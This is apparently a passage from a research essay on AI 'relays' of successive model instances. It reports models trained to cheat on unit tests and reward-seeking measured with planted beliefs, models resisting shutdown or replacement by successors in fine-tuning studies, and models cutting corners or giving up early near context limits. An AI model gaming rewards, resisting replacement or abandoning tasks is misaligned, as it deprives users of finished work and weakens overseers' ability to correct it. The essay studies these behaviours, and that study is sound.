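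They also tried the method on three models with known preferences, each trained to please one authority. The models trained to please the grader and the leadership mostly gave the expected results, but the one trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The absolute size of a gap is therefore less reliable than a change between two versions of a model. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on unit tests showed such a change. On short Python problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred list style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

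For relays, the method can reveal whether an instance's behaviour depends on what it thinks earns reward. An instance might want the repair finished, write good notes out of habit, want to continue its own work or value its successors. None of these gives it a direct reason to change its coding style when the grader's taste changes. But Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, that their definition of reward-seeking includes models that pursue the grader's approval to protect some other objective. An instance that valued its successors might please the grader to keep training from changing that value, and it would get a positive $\Delta$ too.

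The tests were mostly short programming tasks, unlike work that spans many contexts. On complex tasks, the models didn't always use a planted belief, even when they could state it when asked directly. So when the method finds no gap, it is hard to tell whether the model doesn't seek reward or the documents didn't work.

### A grader that stops at the summary

The same design could be used to give models different beliefs about where the episode ends. Redwood Research describes a classic reward-seeker as a model that wants high reward on the current episode, so its behaviour at a summary or handoff should depend on whether it thinks the episode continues afterwards.

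One copy of a relay-trained model would receive documents saying that the grader also counts what the successor achieves on its next task, while users want all effort to go into the current task. The other copy would receive documents saying that the grader counts nothing after the summary, while users want agents to prepare for later tasks. As in the original study, the documents would describe only these preferences, not how models react to them.

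Now suppose the first instance has fixed the TypeError and has ten tool calls left. It can use them to check the fix further, or to work out and write down how to run the project's other tests, which would help only a successor with an unrelated task. Assume an instance prepares for the successor in 80% of attempts if its aim favours doing so, and in 20% otherwise.

| Main aim | Reward continues, users want only the present task | Reward stops, users want preparation | Δ |
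|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the reward | 80% | 20% | +2.8 |
| Doing what users want | 20% | 80% | −2.8 |
| Finishing the present task | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Habit of good notes on the present task | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Continuing its own work, if it sees the next task as its own | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Successors' success | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The measure that Højmark and colleagues used would detect reward-seeking but miss concern for successors, which raises the rate of preparation equally under both beliefs and so cancels out in the subtraction. Researchers would therefore also need to compare the average rate with that of a copy trained on the same sessions without credit for later results. If that credit raised preparation under both beliefs, reward-seeking alone would not explain the increase well.

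Two other explanations would remain. The instance might see the successor as itself, which the researchers could check by making the successor a different model. Or training might have taught it a general habit of preparing for later tasks. If the instance also chose to help in ways that never occurred in training, a habit would be less likely but still possible.

The documents could also change behavior just by drawing attention to their topic. In the honesty experiment, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, probably for this reason. Documents about successors might likewise increase preparation under both beliefs, which would look just like concern for successors. Giving the same documents to the copy without downstream credit would show how much of the increase comes from the reading alone.

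A relay-trained model has also been trained at length with reward that continues past a summary, and a few thousand documents might not override that training. If its behaviour did not change, researchers would need separate evidence that it had accepted the new belief and was using it.

### Hurrying near the end of a window

In September 2025, Cognition was rebuilding its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it noticed that the model behaved differently as it neared its context limit. The model began to summarize its work unprompted and to make decisions faster, as Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’*. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of context left. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety".

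The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and Cognition's experience suggests that this explains the hurry and the extra notes more simply than fear of being cut off or care for the next instance would. When Cognition switched on a window of a million tokens but used only 200,000 of them, the shortcuts stopped. The room actually available hadn't grown, so the cause was probably the model's estimate of how much room it had. This was a developer's trial, not a controlled experiment, and the result fits several aims. An instance that aimed to finish the task, get the score or do all the work itself would have reason to hurry if it estimated that it was almost out of room.

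Anthropic used context resets to deal with the same hurrying in Sonnet 4.5. Resets replace the instance, so we wouldn't expect them to help if it had been hurrying out of concern about being replaced. This is only weak evidence against that motive, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the model knew a reset was coming. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 no longer hurried in the same program. Opus 4.5 might have learned to trust its successors, or it might equally have become better at judging how much context it had left.

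Similar behaviour occurs when there is no successor. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles whose solutions need up to 4,095 moves but fit within the models' limits. The models often gave up, saying the solution would be too long. This accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

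The models overestimated the tokens required by about 24% in attempts with such worries and underestimated them by 19% in the others. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating leads models to give up, but they asked for the estimates only after each attempt, so it's uncertain which caused which. A modest amount of fine-tuning on correct solutions without such worries reduced the behaviour by more than half, so it needn't reflect a deep concern.

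In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) studied newer models that could decide when to compact their context, replacing part of their history with a summary. In tests on 90 research questions, the program warned the models when their context was nearly full. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to the first warning by giving its final answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their context and continued. Finishing was not necessarily premature, since the limit was real. But at tight limits, Opus scored lower than when the program compacted the context automatically, so it may have missed some answers by ending early.

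The timing of compaction depended heavily on one instruction in the prompt, which was to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full. Kimi K3 first compacted at about 84% of a 128,000-token limit with the instruction and at 29% without it. Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction, and compacted at a median of 16% without it. Removing the instruction is a controlled change, and a model's attitude to its successors is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

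Devoto and colleagues suggest that training may have taught some models to keep their context short, since Kimi K3's reinforcement learning penalised overly long rollouts. This is a conjecture, but in a comparable case, SUPO, the model learned to finish within one window when Lu and colleagues penalised relays that ran out of room. A reward that penalises long attempts can thus make a model hurry without any concern for the instance or its successor.

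None of these studies varied whether the model expected a successor. Researchers could help identify the model's aim by telling it, in half the attempts, that a fresh instance with the full record would take over. It would then have less reason to rush if it aimed to get the task finished, but would still hurry if it aimed to complete the work itself.

### Favour toward copies and successors

A few tests measure whether models favour other instances of themselves. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes one in which models rate transcripts and sometimes learn that Claude wrote them. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude's transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism. This is some evidence against a strong general bias in the newer models. But a model gives up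 nothing by rating generously, and the test doesn't involve a successor.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, come closer with a controlled comparison, although they varied the models' self-descriptions, not how far their reward extended. They fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five answers to what "I" refers to: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues included statements about when this self continues and ends, but no wishes or value judgements.

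In one test, a maintainer proposes to shut the model down and give its work to an equally capable substitute, either an identical copy or an unrelated model. In another, the model has built its successor and chooses whether to train it as a continuation of itself, as a subordinate, or as a system that follows the operator.

| What "I" refers to | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute | Makes the successor its continuation |
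|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47% | 58% | 4% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| Model family | 74% | 28% | 48% |
| Goal | 95% | 52% | 44% |
| Preferences | 84% | 13% | 43% |
| Running instance | 11% | 5% | 10% |

These tests help distinguish the aim of continuing one's own work from the aim of finishing the task. The copy and the unrelated substitute can do the work equally well, so an instance that aims only to finish the task has no reason to prefer the copy. A model that values any successor has no obvious reason to prefer the copy either. Without added training, the models slightly favoured the unrelated substitute, but they strongly favoured the copy after being trained to identify with something a copy can share.

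In another scenario, which resembles a relay boundary, the running process ends and a new process with the same weights takes over its work. Models trained to identify with the running instance rejected this replacement 52 percentage points more often than the original models did. An instance that sees itself this way might resist a handoff even when its successor could finish the task equally well.

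The answers also depended on the options. When one option was to let the successor follow the operator, the models without added training chose it in 96% of responses. In a different scenario, where every option either kept or replaced the model's own preferences in the successor, the same models kept them in 98%. The 96% figure suggests that most would leave the decision to the operator, although the 98% figure alone would suggest a strong wish to pass on their preferences.

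All these results are choices that models made in hypothetical, single-turn scenarios. Hao and Ho trained each variant only once, and no model had tools or could act on its choice. The dialogues resemble the tests in content, because a model learned from them that it ends with its process and then had to decide in the tests whether to end that process, but no dialogue taught it to object.

Applying these results to relays requires a further inference. If relay training led a model to regard all instances in the chain as one self, the model might accept its own replacement more readily and prefer identical successors over other models or people. Nobody has tested whether a shared reward has this effect, or whether any such effect depends on the compaction prompt presenting the summary's writer and reader as the same model.
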